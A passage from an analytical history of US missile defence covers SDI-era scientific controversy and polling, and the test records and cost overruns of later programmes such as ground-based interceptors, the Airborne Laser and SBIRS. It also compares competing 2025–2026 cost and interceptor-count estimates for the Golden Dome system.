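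Pressure also came from the Pentagon. Donald Hicks, a senior official in charge of research, told a Senate committee that he did not want to fund anyone who was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reports this and an equally heated remark by Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist and an opponent of SDI. He compared the programme's scientific supporters to Lysenko, whose false theories of heredity had Stalin's backing.

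A petition records only the people who agree with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership list.

| Question | In favour, or agree | Against, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |
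| The Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures | 83% | 11% |

The physicists opposed building the defence but favoured studying it, so most of them shared the petitioners' doubts but not the view that nobody should do the research. The result on testing is too close to call with a sample of this size. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, polled members of the National Academy of Sciences and got a far more lopsided result, with 461 against SDI and 20 for it. But he had told them in his covering letter that SDI was "doomed to failure", and only 36% replied.

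Supporters of SDI also organised. In 1984 Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to make the scientific case for the programme. All three had sided with the Pentagon against Carter's paper that year. In 1986 Seitz also became acting chairman of the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, which had about 90 members.

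The institute is now better known for its later work, which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, two historians of science, describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They argue that a few physicists who had risen through Cold War weapons work, including these three, later cast doubt on well-supported findings about acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. In their view, the men acted out of hostility to communism and then to government regulation. The founders learned through SDI to present a minority opinion as one half of a scientific debate and to ask journalists to give it equal time.

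In the later part of their history, Oreskes and Conway treat a 1983 climate report as an early case of Nierenberg playing down climate change. His son Nicolas and two co-authors objected in 2010, arguing that the report had expressed the agreed view of his whole panel.

SDI is an awkward first chapter for a book about manufactured doubt, because the critics were the doubters and the institute's founders were confident about a technology that nobody had built. SDI's supporters were also sometimes right about the physics, as in the dispute over the number of laser satellites. Seitz's committee also included John Wheeler, one of the leading physicists of the twentieth century, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos.

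Oreskes and Conway's account of how the institute worked is better supported. On the narrower question of whether SDI could protect the population, the random-sample poll shows that the institute's founders held a minority view among physicists. Readers who saw one expert quoted on each side would not have known this.

### What the money produced

In 1986 aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people who worked on SDI. They found nothing to justify official talk of "genuine breakthroughs", according to Physics Today. Five years later John Conyers, a House committee chairman, listed the large projects that SDIO had since abandoned. Cirincione puts their costs at $1 billion each for the free-electron laser and a satellite to detect launches, $866 million for an aircraft carrying infrared sensors, $720 million for an orbiting chemical laser and $700 million for the neutral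 particle beam. These total about $4.3 billion, or 14% of what SDI had spent by 1993.

An abandoned project can still produce something useful, but judging what SDI added requires comparing it with what would have happened without it. Abrahamson's testimony implied that the Pentagon would have spent more than half as much on similar research anyway, so much of the work would have gone ahead without Reagan's speech, though more slowly and perhaps with less emphasis on space.

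Later American missile defences depend on hit-to-kill guidance, but the Army was already working on it in the Homing Overlay Experiment before SDI began. SDI's contribution was to make the vehicles much smaller, as Livermore did with its early Brilliant Pebbles, although none of those hit a target.

SDI also paid for small, light cameras and infrared sensors. In January 1994 SDIO's successor and NASA used some of them on Clementine, a space probe that mapped the Moon. The mission showed that such equipment could work for months in space at a modest cost, but it could not show whether the sensors would pick out a warhead among decoys, as SDIO had needed them to do.

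Critics worried more about the civilian research that SDI might displace. Robert Park of the American Physical Society complained in 1986 that the Pentagon already controlled 73% of federal research and development while American industry was struggling against foreign competitors. Some new physics graduates said they could not find jobs outside defence. These were real losses for the people concerned, but nobody can say what the same scientists would have discovered elsewhere, and some of them, like Shealy, used SDI's money for work they would have wanted to do anyway.

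The answer is more definite for adaptive optics, the use of flexible mirrors to correct for air turbulence. Measuring the turbulence requires a bright point of light in the sky, and few stars are bright enough. In 1982, before Reagan's speech, the physicist William Happer suggested to the Pentagon that a laser could create an artificial star by lighting up sodium atoms about 90 kilometres overhead. Military scientists developed artificial stars in secret over the next decade, partly with SDI money. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, independently had the idea of using artificial stars and published it in 1985. Astronomers would therefore have had the method without SDI, but they lacked the money to develop it quickly and could not use the military results until the Air Force declassified them in 1991.

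## Missile-defence programmes after SDI, 1993 to 2024

SDI was a single programme, and it could have failed for reasons unique to it. SDIO's successor, which became the Missile Defense Agency in 2002, has run many programmes since. The United States left the ABM Treaty that year, and the agency was soon spending $7 billion to $9.5 billion a year, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010). These later programmes had much more freedom to test and deploy than Brilliant Pebbles did.

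### Five troubled programmes

The table covers five well-known programmes. Most of the figures come from GAO reviews, including *Missile Warning Satellites* (2021). Those for the Kinetic Energy Interceptor come from congressional testimony by the Missile Defense Agency's director, O'Reilly (2009). The $53 billion is in 2019 dollars, and the other amounts may mix dollars from different years.

| Programme | Purpose | First plan | Result |
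|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptors | Stop a few ICBMs from North Korea or Iran in midcourse | Start fielding in 2004, under a presidential order of 2002 | Fielding began on time; about $53 billion spent by 2020; 12 hits in 20 tests |
| Airborne Laser | Destroy missiles in their boost phase from a converted Boeing 747 | $2.5 billion to develop, in service in 2006 | Over $5 billion spent; two test missiles destroyed in 2010; cancelled |
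| Kinetic Energy Interceptor | Hit missiles in their boost phase with a very fast rocket | $4.6 billion and 5½ years | Estimate rose to $8.9 billion and 12 to 14 years; cancelled in 2009 |
| Redesigned Kill Vehicle | Replace the part of a ground-based interceptor that hits the warhead | $0.87 billion and 6½ years | Estimate rose to $2.91 billion and 10¾ years; cancelled in 2019 after $1.21 billion |
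| Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) | Detect missile launches from orbit | $5.6 billion, first launch in 2002 | $20.3 billion by 2020; first launch in 2011; in service |

The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) works, although it cost more than three times its first estimate. GAO blames the Air Force for starting with immature technology and unclear requirements, and for underestimating the software. Ground software that could make full use of the sensors arrived in August 2019, eight years after the first satellite. The programme had largely overcome its problems by the later satellites, which the United States depends on for warning of an attack.

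The Redesigned Kill Vehicle programme produced nothing usable, although its managers had years of warning. To save money, the Missile Defense Agency chose commercial parts and components from a Navy interceptor. GAO found that specialists at Johns Hopkins University had described the risks of those parts in May 2010. The agency waived the relevant requirements for the Navy interceptor in 2015 because a redesign would have cost too much and taken too long. At a review in March 2017, the kill vehicle's managers concluded that they could remove almost all the risk. One outside reviewer warned that the schedule left no time for repairs if they were wrong. Tests of the parts went badly the following year. The reviewer, who had by then become the Pentagon's head of research, ended the programme in August 2019.

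### The ground-based interceptors' test record

The interceptors in Alaska and California are the closest the United States has to the limited defence that Congress chose in 1991. A large rocket carries each kill vehicle into space, where the vehicle uses its own sensors to find the warhead and hits it at a combined speed of about ten kilometres a second. The United States had 44 interceptors in service by 2020.

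The table below combines the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) with two later hits from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record*.

| Years | Hits | Misses | Causes of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 5 | 3 | Sensor cooling failed; kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket (twice) |
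| 2004–2005 | 0 | 2 | Interceptor did not launch because of a software setting; a silo arm did not retract |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 0 | |
| 2010–2013 | 0 | 3 | Sensor and kill vehicle performed poorly; guidance error in the last seconds; kill vehicle did not separate |
| 2014–2023 | 4 | 0 | |

That makes 12 hits in 20 tests, or 60%. The Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, gives 57% because it also counts a 2007 test in which the target malfunctioned and the crew never fired. GAO counts only tests of interceptors built like those in service. It also leaves out a 2006 flight that hit its target, although the test did not require a hit, partly because the Pentagon's testing director judged that the hit would not have destroyed a real warhead. By GAO's method, the record as of 2019 was five hits in eight tests, and a hit in December 2023 makes it six in nine. These differences matter little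 with so few tests, because 12 hits in 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%.

In five of the eight misses, the kill vehicle could not search for its target because the interceptor did not leave its silo or the vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Engineers can correct such faults, and the vehicle hit its target in 12 of the 15 tests in which it separated. But the other five tests, a quarter of the total, provided no evidence about the most difficult part of the task, finding and hitting the target.

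In a real attack, commanders would fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting and they fail independently, four would stop a warhead about 97% of the time. The fleet of 44 could engage 11 warheads this way, with about a 75% chance of stopping them all. If two convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, the fleet could engage only three warheads.

The assumption that interceptors fail independently of one another has already proved wrong once. A test in December 2010 exposed a design flaw in kill vehicles that the Missile Defense Agency had already put into service, and fixing them cost $186 million. If North Korea had attacked before the test, firing more interceptors with the same flaw might not have helped.

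The agency ran its most demanding test in March 2019, when it fired two interceptors at a mock ICBM with countermeasures. The first destroyed the target, and the second struck one of the remaining objects, as planned. But GAO noted in 2020 that the agency had not yet tried an interception at night or against several missiles at once. The agency had planned up to four tests a year and averaged less than one. The Pentagon's testing office had said for more than a decade that it could not calculate how effective the system was, because there had been too few flight and ground tests.

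### Boost-phase defence, studied again

Hitting missiles in their boost phase would avoid decoys, and the Missile Defense Agency spent heavily on it after 2002. In July 2003 an American Physical Society panel published a study of whether boost-phase defence could work against North Korea and Iran. It found that the United States would need a thousand or more interceptors in orbit to stop a single missile, and that launching them would take five to ten times the country's annual launch capacity. The formula for the absentee ratio gives a similar number when interceptors have about a minute to fly. Interceptors on land or at sea might reach a slow-burning liquid-fuelled missile, but solid-fuelled missiles would probably burn out before interceptors could reach them. North Korea first flew a solid-fuelled ICBM in April 2023.

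The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reached much the same conclusion in *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012). It estimated that even a limited fleet of 650 satellites would cost about $300 billion over 20 years, or roughly $460 million per satellite. Cooper had claimed about $11 million per Brilliant Pebble, also over 20 years. Inflation since 1991 explains only a small part of the difference. The council was not opposed to missile defence and recommended spending the money on better midcourse defences instead.

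The Airborne Laser showed that a chemical laser could destroy a rising missile. In February 2010 it shot down one liquid-fuelled and one solid-fuelled missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But its range was too short. In 2003 physicists had estimated the range at about 600 kilometres against a liquid-fuelled ICBM and 300 against a solid-fuelled one. Stars and Stripes' *A look at four ill-fated missile defense programs*, based on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the aircraft would have had to fly near or inside the enemy's borders, and that staying at a safer distance would have required a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful. Since the power needed rises with the square of the distance, such a laser would reach about five times as far.

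Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress in 2009 that he knew nobody in his department who thought the Airborne Laser "should, or would, ever be operationally deployed". He cancelled a planned second aircraft and kept the first for research. Collina and Davenport's *Airborne Laser Mothballed* reports that the programme ended after 16 years and cost $5 billion.

The Kinetic Energy Interceptor also had to be close to its target. It was about 40 feet long, so the Navy would have had to rebuild ships to carry it, and launch sites on land would have been dangerously near the enemy. The National Research Council's panel concluded that the system "would have had negligible utility" even if its tests had succeeded. The Pentagon had already cancelled it, with about 15% of the work done.

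### Defences against shorter-range missiles

Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Aegis system have better records, but against easier targets. The first claims for Patriot were badly wrong. On 15 February 1991, during the Gulf War, President Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged, or 98%. By 1992 the Army was claiming success rates of about 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. That year GAO reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the engagements.

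George Lewis and Theodore Postol of MIT studied news video and concluded that Patriot had missed in at least 28 of 29 attempts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Patriot's defenders objected, fairly, that television cameras were too slow to judge by, since the two missiles closed by roughly 100 metres between frames. The estimates also measure different things, because an explosion beside a Scud can damage it or knock it off course without destroying the warhead. The evidence cannot establish Patriot's true success rate, but it rules out anything close to 98%.

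Patriot hit all six of its targets on the test range before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scuds were not designed to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, but they did, and the pieces corkscrewed, which the test targets had not done.

The Army later added a hit-to-kill interceptor, PAC-3, to Patriot and kept improved versions of the older exploding interceptor in service. By the Army's own count, its Patriots stopped all nine missiles heading for places they were defending in the 2003 Iraq war. This is a much better result, but a system that stops only about 72% of missiles would still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping nine in a row. Patriot also shot down friendly aircraft in the same war.

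THAAD, a mobile Army system that intercepts missiles late in their flight, has not missed in a test since its current test programme began in 2006. The Alliance credits it with 16 hits, but the last was against a simulated target. An earlier version missed in its first six attempts, between 1995 and 1999, so the perfect record depends partly on where the count begins. Even so, the later results suggest that the developers learned from the early failures.

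Aegis has hit about four in five of its test targets. The Missile Defense Agency counted 40 hits in 49 attempts by December 2018, and operator error caused two of the misses. The Alliance's list of tests shows that the newest long-range interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, has hit five of its seven targets, including a mock ICBM in November 2020.

Israel's defences against ballistic missiles include Arrow and David's Sling, which it developed with the United States. After Iran's attack in April 2024, Israel's military announced that the defenders had stopped 99% of more than 300 drones and missiles, which would mean that only about three got through. That is hard to reconcile with the American Physical Society's estimate that 60% to 80% of the ballistic missiles that did not fail on their own were intercepted. At those rates, if only three got through, no more than about 15 of Iran's 120 or so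 ballistic missiles had worked. The 99% figure would badly mislead anyone judging a defence against ICBMs.

Shorter-range missiles are easier targets mainly because they are slower. A missile with a range of 600 kilometres needs a speed of only about 2.4 kilometres a second, compared with about seven for an ICBM's warhead, so it takes about 40 seconds to cover 100 kilometres instead of 14. Many short-range missiles also spend much of their flight in air thick enough to strip away decoys, and the defender can put interceptors beside what they protect.

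A defence can also miss some missiles and still be useful if they carry conventional warheads. This matters because a defence that stops 80% of missiles has only about a 1% chance of stopping 20 out of 20. Defences against short-range missiles are also widely useful. O'Reilly told Congress in 2009 that countries outside NATO, Russia and China had more than 5,900 ballistic missiles, 93% of them short-range.

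### Why the plans went wrong

GAO's *Case Studies 1, 14*, a review of military space programmes, found that officials tended to start programmes before knowing whether they could meet the requirements with the resources available, largely because they were under pressure to secure funding. Once Congress had approved an unrealistic budget, the Pentagon had to keep moving money between programmes, which caused further delays. This describes SBIRS well. It also fits the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, whose managers chose commercial parts partly because they seemed cheap, as Lowell Wood had done for Brilliant Pebbles.

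The Missile Defense Agency added to the ground-based interceptors' problems by deploying them before testing them. To meet President George W. Bush's 2004 deadline, it built and installed the interceptors while engineers were still developing the technology. It produced three versions of the kill vehicle for service, each before that version had hit a target in a test. For the next interceptor, the agency agreed to require two successful interceptions before production.

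Some programmes failed even though they were not rushed. GAO reported in 2006 that the Airborne Laser and the Kinetic Energy Interceptor were following the cautious approach it recommended, proving the technology before committing to the next step. The Pentagon later cancelled both. Their range was too short, a problem that careful management could reveal but not fix. The cautious approach did save money on the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, which ended long before the Pentagon would have bought a fleet.

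The goals also kept changing. The agency wanted the Kinetic Energy Interceptor to work in midcourse as well as in the boost phase, and the expected price of each interceptor rose from $25 million to more than $50 million. O'Reilly blamed the growing requirements and cost, and said the contractor was not the main problem.

Changing goals make overruns hard to measure, because managers can move the baseline. O'Reilly testified that the agency's contracts, worth $37 billion, were on course to exceed their budgets by about 6%. But he also said the agency had revised its contracts 31 times, adding nearly $14 billion to their value. If the $37 billion includes those additions, the contracts had grown by about 60% since they began. Some of the added money paid for extra work, so the actual overrun was probably between 6% and 60%.

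His predecessor, Henry Obering, had defended the Airborne Laser in similar terms. In Satellite Today's *GAO Says Airborne Laser Costs Up Markedly* (2008), he conceded that costs had risen sharply since 2001 but said they had stayed within expected limits for the last several years. Both statements can be true, but Congress needed the first plan as well as the latest one to judge the programme. In 2009 the agency failed to report the total cost estimates it had promised.

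Adaptation by opponents, the explanation that SDI's critics stressed most, had little to do with these cancellations. The United States has never fired its ground-based interceptors at a real attack, so nobody knows how North Korean decoys would affect them. In 2009 the threat was growing more slowly than planners had expected. According to SpaceNews, O'Reilly said that North Korea and Iran were building launch sites 10 to 20 times more slowly than analysts had predicted in 2002. The Pentagon therefore cut the planned fleet from 44 interceptors to 30, then restored the number to 44 four years later.

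### Are these programmes unusual?

Most large projects cost more than planned. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in Flyvbjerg's database met their targets for both cost and time. The average cost overrun is 60% for aerospace projects and 53% for defence, compared with 157% for the Olympic Games, 120% for nuclear power stations, 39% for railways and 1% for solar power.

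By that standard, the Kinetic Energy Interceptor's cost growth of 93% was worse than average but not unusual. The Redesigned Kill Vehicle's cost estimate rose by 234%, and the cost of SBIRS grew by about 260%. Flyvbjerg's data include similarly large overruns. About a fifth of the defence projects in the data overran by half or more, and the average overrun in that group was about 250%.

American weapons programmes in general do somewhat better. GAO found that 96 major programmes in 2008 had exceeded their first estimates by 25% in total cost and 42% in development cost, with an average delay of 22 months. SatNews' *GAO Report Cites $11 Billion Cost Overruns and Launch Delivery Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a 32% increase across the Space Force's main programmes. These figures come from different years and baselines, but they suggest that military space programmes exceed their estimates by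 only a little more than other weapons programmes do.

The five programmes in the first table look much worse than these averages partly because they are famous for their problems. The Los Angeles Times investigation has the same bias. The Los Angeles Times chose its four programmes, which cost almost $10 billion in all, because they had failed. A 2009 GAO list of military space programmes is more balanced, and includes two communications programmes that few people outside the field have heard of. The estimate for one, a set of satellites, had risen from $6.2 billion to $10.3 billion, even though the Air Force was buying one fewer. The other, begun in 2004, was slightly under its first estimate of $6.5 billion.

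A fairer test of the weapons is to count all six major ones that the Missile Defense Agency was working on at the start of 2009, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Aegis, THAAD and the ground-based interceptors are in service. The Pentagon abandoned the Airborne Laser, the Kinetic Energy Interceptor and the Multiple Kill Vehicle. The Multiple Kill Vehicle would have carried 8 to 20 tiny interceptors on one rocket to destroy a warhead and all its decoys together. It cost $700 million and never reached a test flight.

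Three of the six weapons therefore reached service, a much better record than SDI's. The sample is small, but all three abandoned weapons were meant to address problems that SDI's designers had failed to solve. Two were for intercepting missiles in the boost phase and the third was for dealing with decoys. Aegis and THAAD succeeded mainly against shorter-range missiles. The ground-based interceptors, the only weapons of the six built mainly to stop ICBMs, have the weakest test record of the three in service.

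## Golden Dome, 2025 to 2026

After the Pentagon dropped the Airborne Laser and the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, it had no weapon in development for hitting ICBMs in their boost phase. President Donald Trump revived the goal of boost-phase interception on 27 January 2025, a week into his second term. *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), his executive order published in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Defense 60 days to plan a national missile shield. The plan had to include "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept", meaning large numbers of interceptors in orbit.

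Since leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the United States had aimed only to stop accidental launches and attacks by small hostile states. Trump now asked for protection against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China as well as North Korea. Hypersonic missiles fly very fast and manoeuvre in flight. He also wanted ways to destroy missiles before launch and a last line of defence for cities. He wrote that SDI "was canceled before its goal could be realized". That is a fair description of Brilliant Pebbles but not of Reagan's full shield, which SDIO never managed to design.

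Pentagon planners prepared three versions, which an official described to Fortune (2025) as medium, high and "extra high" in cost. They differed mainly in the number of satellites, sensors and orbiting interceptors. On 20 May, in his *Opening Remarks to the Press Announcing Golden Dome Anti-Missile Defense System Design* (2025), Trump said he had chosen one. Reagan had avoided naming a price or a date, but Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be finished in "about three years", with a success rate "very close to 100%". He put General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force in charge.

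### A later date and a narrower goal

Officials have since raised the cost slightly, moved the completion date by about seven years and put smaller attacks first.

| Date | Official cost | Completion | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | None given | None given | Stop missiles of all kinds from any adversary |
| May 2025 | $175 billion | About three years | Stop close to 100% of them |
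| March 2026 | $185 billion over ten years | | |
| September 2026 | | First stage in 2028, second in 2035 | Give priority to decapitation strikes and attacks by small states |

Guetlein described the two stages on 17 September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first will connect existing weapons and sensors. The second will add "next-generation technologies", including directed energy. He said the programme was giving priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on the leaders who would order retaliation.

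Russia or China could fire a few missiles at Washington, but stopping those is a much smaller problem than stopping either country's whole arsenal. SDI's planners took until 1991, eight years after Reagan's speech, to settle on defending against limited attacks, while Golden Dome's director reached a similar priority in 20 months. The narrower goal is also easier to justify, because an enemy has less reason to strike first if American leaders would survive long enough to respond. But this priority does not rule out a larger defence later, and the Pentagon has kept most of the design secret.

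The plan for 2035 depends partly on weapons that may not be ready. The American Physical Society reported in 2025 that experts widely agreed lasers able to disable an ICBM in its boost phase would not be feasible within 15 years. By then the Army had sent lasers of 10 to 50 kilowatts to the Middle East to try against drones and other short-range threats, far less than the roughly three megawatts the Airborne Laser's designers had wanted. Directed-energy weapons could still contribute to Golden Dome by 2035, but more plausibly against drones and cruise missiles than against ICBMs.

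### The $1.2 trillion estimate

On 12 May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a defence broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. This is more than six times Guetlein's figure, but it covers twice as many years. The Pentagon had not published its design, so the CBO drew up its own.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists the parts of the system in CBO's estimate. The ground-based defences would consist of three sites with 60 large interceptors each against ICBMs, four sites with 48 of the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptors each, and 35 regional sites with THAAD, Patriot and similar weapons. New satellites to track missiles would cost about $90 billion. The largest item would be a fleet of 7,800 interceptors in orbit, at $743 billion.

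That fleet of 7,800 interceptors could attack ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time, so it would need 780 in orbit for each missile. According to the reasoning quoted by the defence news site TWZ, if each missile needs two shots, 20 interceptors must always be close enough to fire, and the absentee ratio determines how many must be in orbit to ensure this. The satellites would fly at 300 to 500 kilometres, where the thin air gradually drags them down, so each would last about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit would mean replacing nearly 1,600 a year. Over 20 years the United States would need about 30,000.

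The analysts put the average cost at $22 million per satellite, including launch. At that price, the first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion, almost all of Guetlein's ten-year budget. The estimate excludes another type of orbiting interceptor that the Pentagon is considering for the midcourse phase.

Even at this price, CBO's design would not have met Trump's goal. It could deal with an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but a full-scale attack by either Russia or China would overwhelm it. CBO added that opponents might respond by building more missiles or better countermeasures.

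Guetlein rejects such estimates. He told lawmakers that outsiders take the cost of an existing system and "multiply it out", as quoted in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). "That is not what Golden Dome is doing," he said. In March he had said he would hold costs down by using existing communications equipment, and that larger savings would need directed energy, artificial intelligence and better data processing.

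He is right that CBO priced the president's order and not the Pentagon's plan, as CBO's analysts said. They explained that the gap might exist because the Pentagon was planning a smaller system, or because it was paying for some of the interceptors from other budgets. They could not find out which, because the Pentagon refused their requests for briefings, according to David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security work. Guetlein's September announcement supports the first explanation, at least in part.

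An independent estimate also suggests that $175 billion could buy a limited system, but not the one Trump described. In *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*, Harrison (2025), a defence budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, priced six possible versions of Golden Dome at between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion over 20 years. One version stayed within $175 billion for its first five years by buying mostly weapons already in production, with a small number of orbiting interceptors. It would still take more than three years to build, could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, and would cost $471 billion over 20 years. The $3.6 trillion version came closest to Trump's "very close to 100%" but still fell short.

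### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the number of interceptors vary even more than estimates of the cost. The American Physical Society calculated the number for attacks by North Korea. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, also considered Russian and Chinese missiles. The table uses the second study's results for an interceptor that flies at four kilometres a second and is fired 30 seconds after the missile is launched.

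| Estimate | Attack | Interceptors in orbit | For each missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 10 ICBMs, with two shots at each | 7,800 | 780 |
| Harrison | 10 ICBMs | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| American Physical Society | 10 North Korean liquid-fuelled missiles, no time to decide | 4,000 | 400 |
| The same | The same, with 30 seconds to decide | 5,500 | 550 |
| The same | 10 North Korean solid-fuelled missiles, no time to decide | 16,000 | 1,600 |
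| The same | The same, with 30 seconds to decide | 36,000 | 3,600 |
| Lair and colleagues | 34 Russian Sarmat missiles | 2,646 | 78 |
| The same | 110 Chinese solid-fuelled missiles | 27,319 | 248 |
| The same | 4 hypothetical fast-burning North Korean missiles | 5,646 | 1,412 |

Most of the variation comes from how much time the interceptor has to fly. The liquid-fuelled North Korean missile burns for 289 seconds and the solid-fuelled one for about 170. The Chinese missile burns for about 190 seconds in Lair and colleagues' model, and the hypothetical one for 100. Small changes in the missile's burn time or the defender's reaction time greatly change the absentee ratio. Against the solid-fuelled missile, giving a commander 30 seconds to decide whether to fire more than doubles the fleet required.

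The estimates make different assumptions about those seconds. The American Physical Society allowed 65 seconds before firing at a liquid-fuelled missile, or 45 seconds for a solid-fuelled one, plus any time to decide. Lair and colleagues tried 15, 30 and 45 seconds for the whole process. They infer that CBO assumed about 15 seconds, which would leave almost no time for a human decision and might lead the system to fire at a peaceful space launch.

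CBO's published numbers are consistent with that inference. If 20 of 7,800 interceptors must be within reach, that is one in 390. The absentee-ratio formula then implies that each must be able to fly about 650 kilometres, which takes about 160 seconds at four kilometres a second. If a missile burns for three minutes, the defender has about 20 seconds to detect it and fire. At that interceptor speed, CBO's total would be too low if a president wanted even half a minute to decide. Faster interceptors would allow more time.

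Estimates of the number of interceptors needed also depend on the formula used. Lair and colleagues adapted one that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 to promote Brilliant Pebbles. It ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate and spreads the fleet evenly over the latitudes it patrols. The American Physical Society allowed for acceleration and required at least one interceptor within reach of every missile at every moment, which often means having more than one within reach. For the society's case of a solid-fuelled missile and no decision time, the simpler formula gives about 480 interceptors instead of 1,600. Lair and colleagues call their results a first approximation, and this comparison suggests that those results favour the defence.

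The low number for Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile, is also misleading because Lair and colleagues counted any hit up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when the missile would already have released most of its warheads. If the interceptors had to arrive before burnout, the same formula would give about 5,500 interceptors instead of 2,646. Even a hit during the boost phase may not destroy the warhead, which can carry on and fall short of its target, possibly on an allied country. The closer the target is to the launch site, the earlier the interceptor must strike. The American Physical Society's estimates therefore do not cover Alaska and some northern American cities, which would take many more interceptors to defend.

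Faster interceptors would shrink the fleet, but they need bigger rockets, which make each satellite heavier. Using a method by the physicist David Wright, Lair and colleagues calculated that a satellite carrying a four-kilometre-a-second interceptor would weigh 715 kilograms. The weight would rise to 1,835 kilograms at six kilometres a second and 5,420 kilograms at eight. Against the Chinese missiles, the fastest version would cut the fleet from about 27,000 to 7,100 but raise the initial cost from $118 billion to $171 billion.

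These weights also cast doubt on the cheapest proposal from industry. In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton offered 2,000 satellites called Brilliant Swarms for about $25 billion. Each would weigh 40 to 80 kilograms, which Wright concluded was far too light.

### What cheap launch changes

Supporters of Golden Dome argue that the economics have changed since SDI. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) suggests that commercial space technology may have made orbiting interceptors viable. A piece published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that a layered defence including them is "achievable today". It adds that the United States cannot rely on threatening North Korea and Iran with retaliation, because they might not respond to deterrence in the ordinary way.

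Critics concede part of this. Jeffrey Lewis, one of Lair's co-authors, told Scientific American that the "killer argument" against orbiting interceptors in the 1980s was that nobody could launch thousands of satellites. SpaceX now has about 10,500 Starlink internet satellites in orbit. In 2003 an American Physical Society panel found that launching a boost-phase defence would take five to ten times the annual US launch capacity, an objection that has since lost most of its force.

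Launch has also become much cheaper. Lair and colleagues report that a Falcon 9 flight can cost SpaceX as little as $15 million, or about $860 per kilogram. In early 2026 the company raised the price it charges customers to $74 million, or about $4,200 per kilogram. CBO assumed $500 per kilogram, which it expects from larger rockets now in development, such as SpaceX's Starship.

But launch was only one of the large expenses. In May 2025, CBO updated older estimates of the cost of orbiting interceptors. According to Defense News (2025), the highest was $831 billion for 2,000 interceptors over 20 years, including about $335 billion for launch. Cheaper launch lowered the top of the range to $542 billion. Even with free launch, it would have been almost $500 billion.

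A few years before Golden Dome, Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said he was "very, very, very, very tired" of hearing that space-based missile defence was unaffordable, and put the cost at $20 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No, Space-Based Missile Defense Will Not Cost Only $20 Billion* replied that this would cover only the launches.

The price of the interceptor is now the biggest uncertainty in the cost of each satellite. Lair and colleagues assumed $1.3 million, based on the old plans for Brilliant Pebbles, and described this as a best case that the Pentagon is unlikely to achieve. Today's SM-3 Block IIA costs almost $30 million, including its rocket. With $1.3 million interceptors and current launch prices, launch makes up about 70% of their total for the slowest version. CBO assumes expensive satellites and cheap future rockets, and launch makes up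 less than 5% of its total.

Mass production might bring the price down. The American Physical Society cites a Starlink plan for 12,000 satellites at about $3 million per tonne, including launch. The older estimates it used for interceptors were $32 million to $54 million per tonne. It accepts that savings on launch could reduce the cost of an orbiting defence tenfold or more. But no Pentagon programme has yet achieved such savings across a whole system, and commercial operators often accept less reliable satellites. A few failures among thousands of internet satellites do little harm, but a gap in a missile defence at the wrong moment could lead to the destruction of a city.

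Nitze's marginal cost test shows how much these savings matter. The American Physical Society puts the price of one more ICBM at about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III. The table compares that price with the cost of the extra interceptors needed to stop the missile.

| Assumptions | Interceptors to stop one more missile | Cost | Multiple of the missile's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's fleet and prices | 780 | $17 billion | About 860 |
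| American Physical Society, liquid-fuelled missile, 30 seconds to decide, older prices | 550 | $10–18 billion | 500 to 900 |
| The same fleet at Starlink's price per tonne | 550 | $1.1 billion | About 55 |
| Lair and colleagues' Chinese missile, current launch prices | 248 | $1.1 billion | About 53 |
| The same at $500 per kilogram | 248 | $0.4 billion | About 20 |

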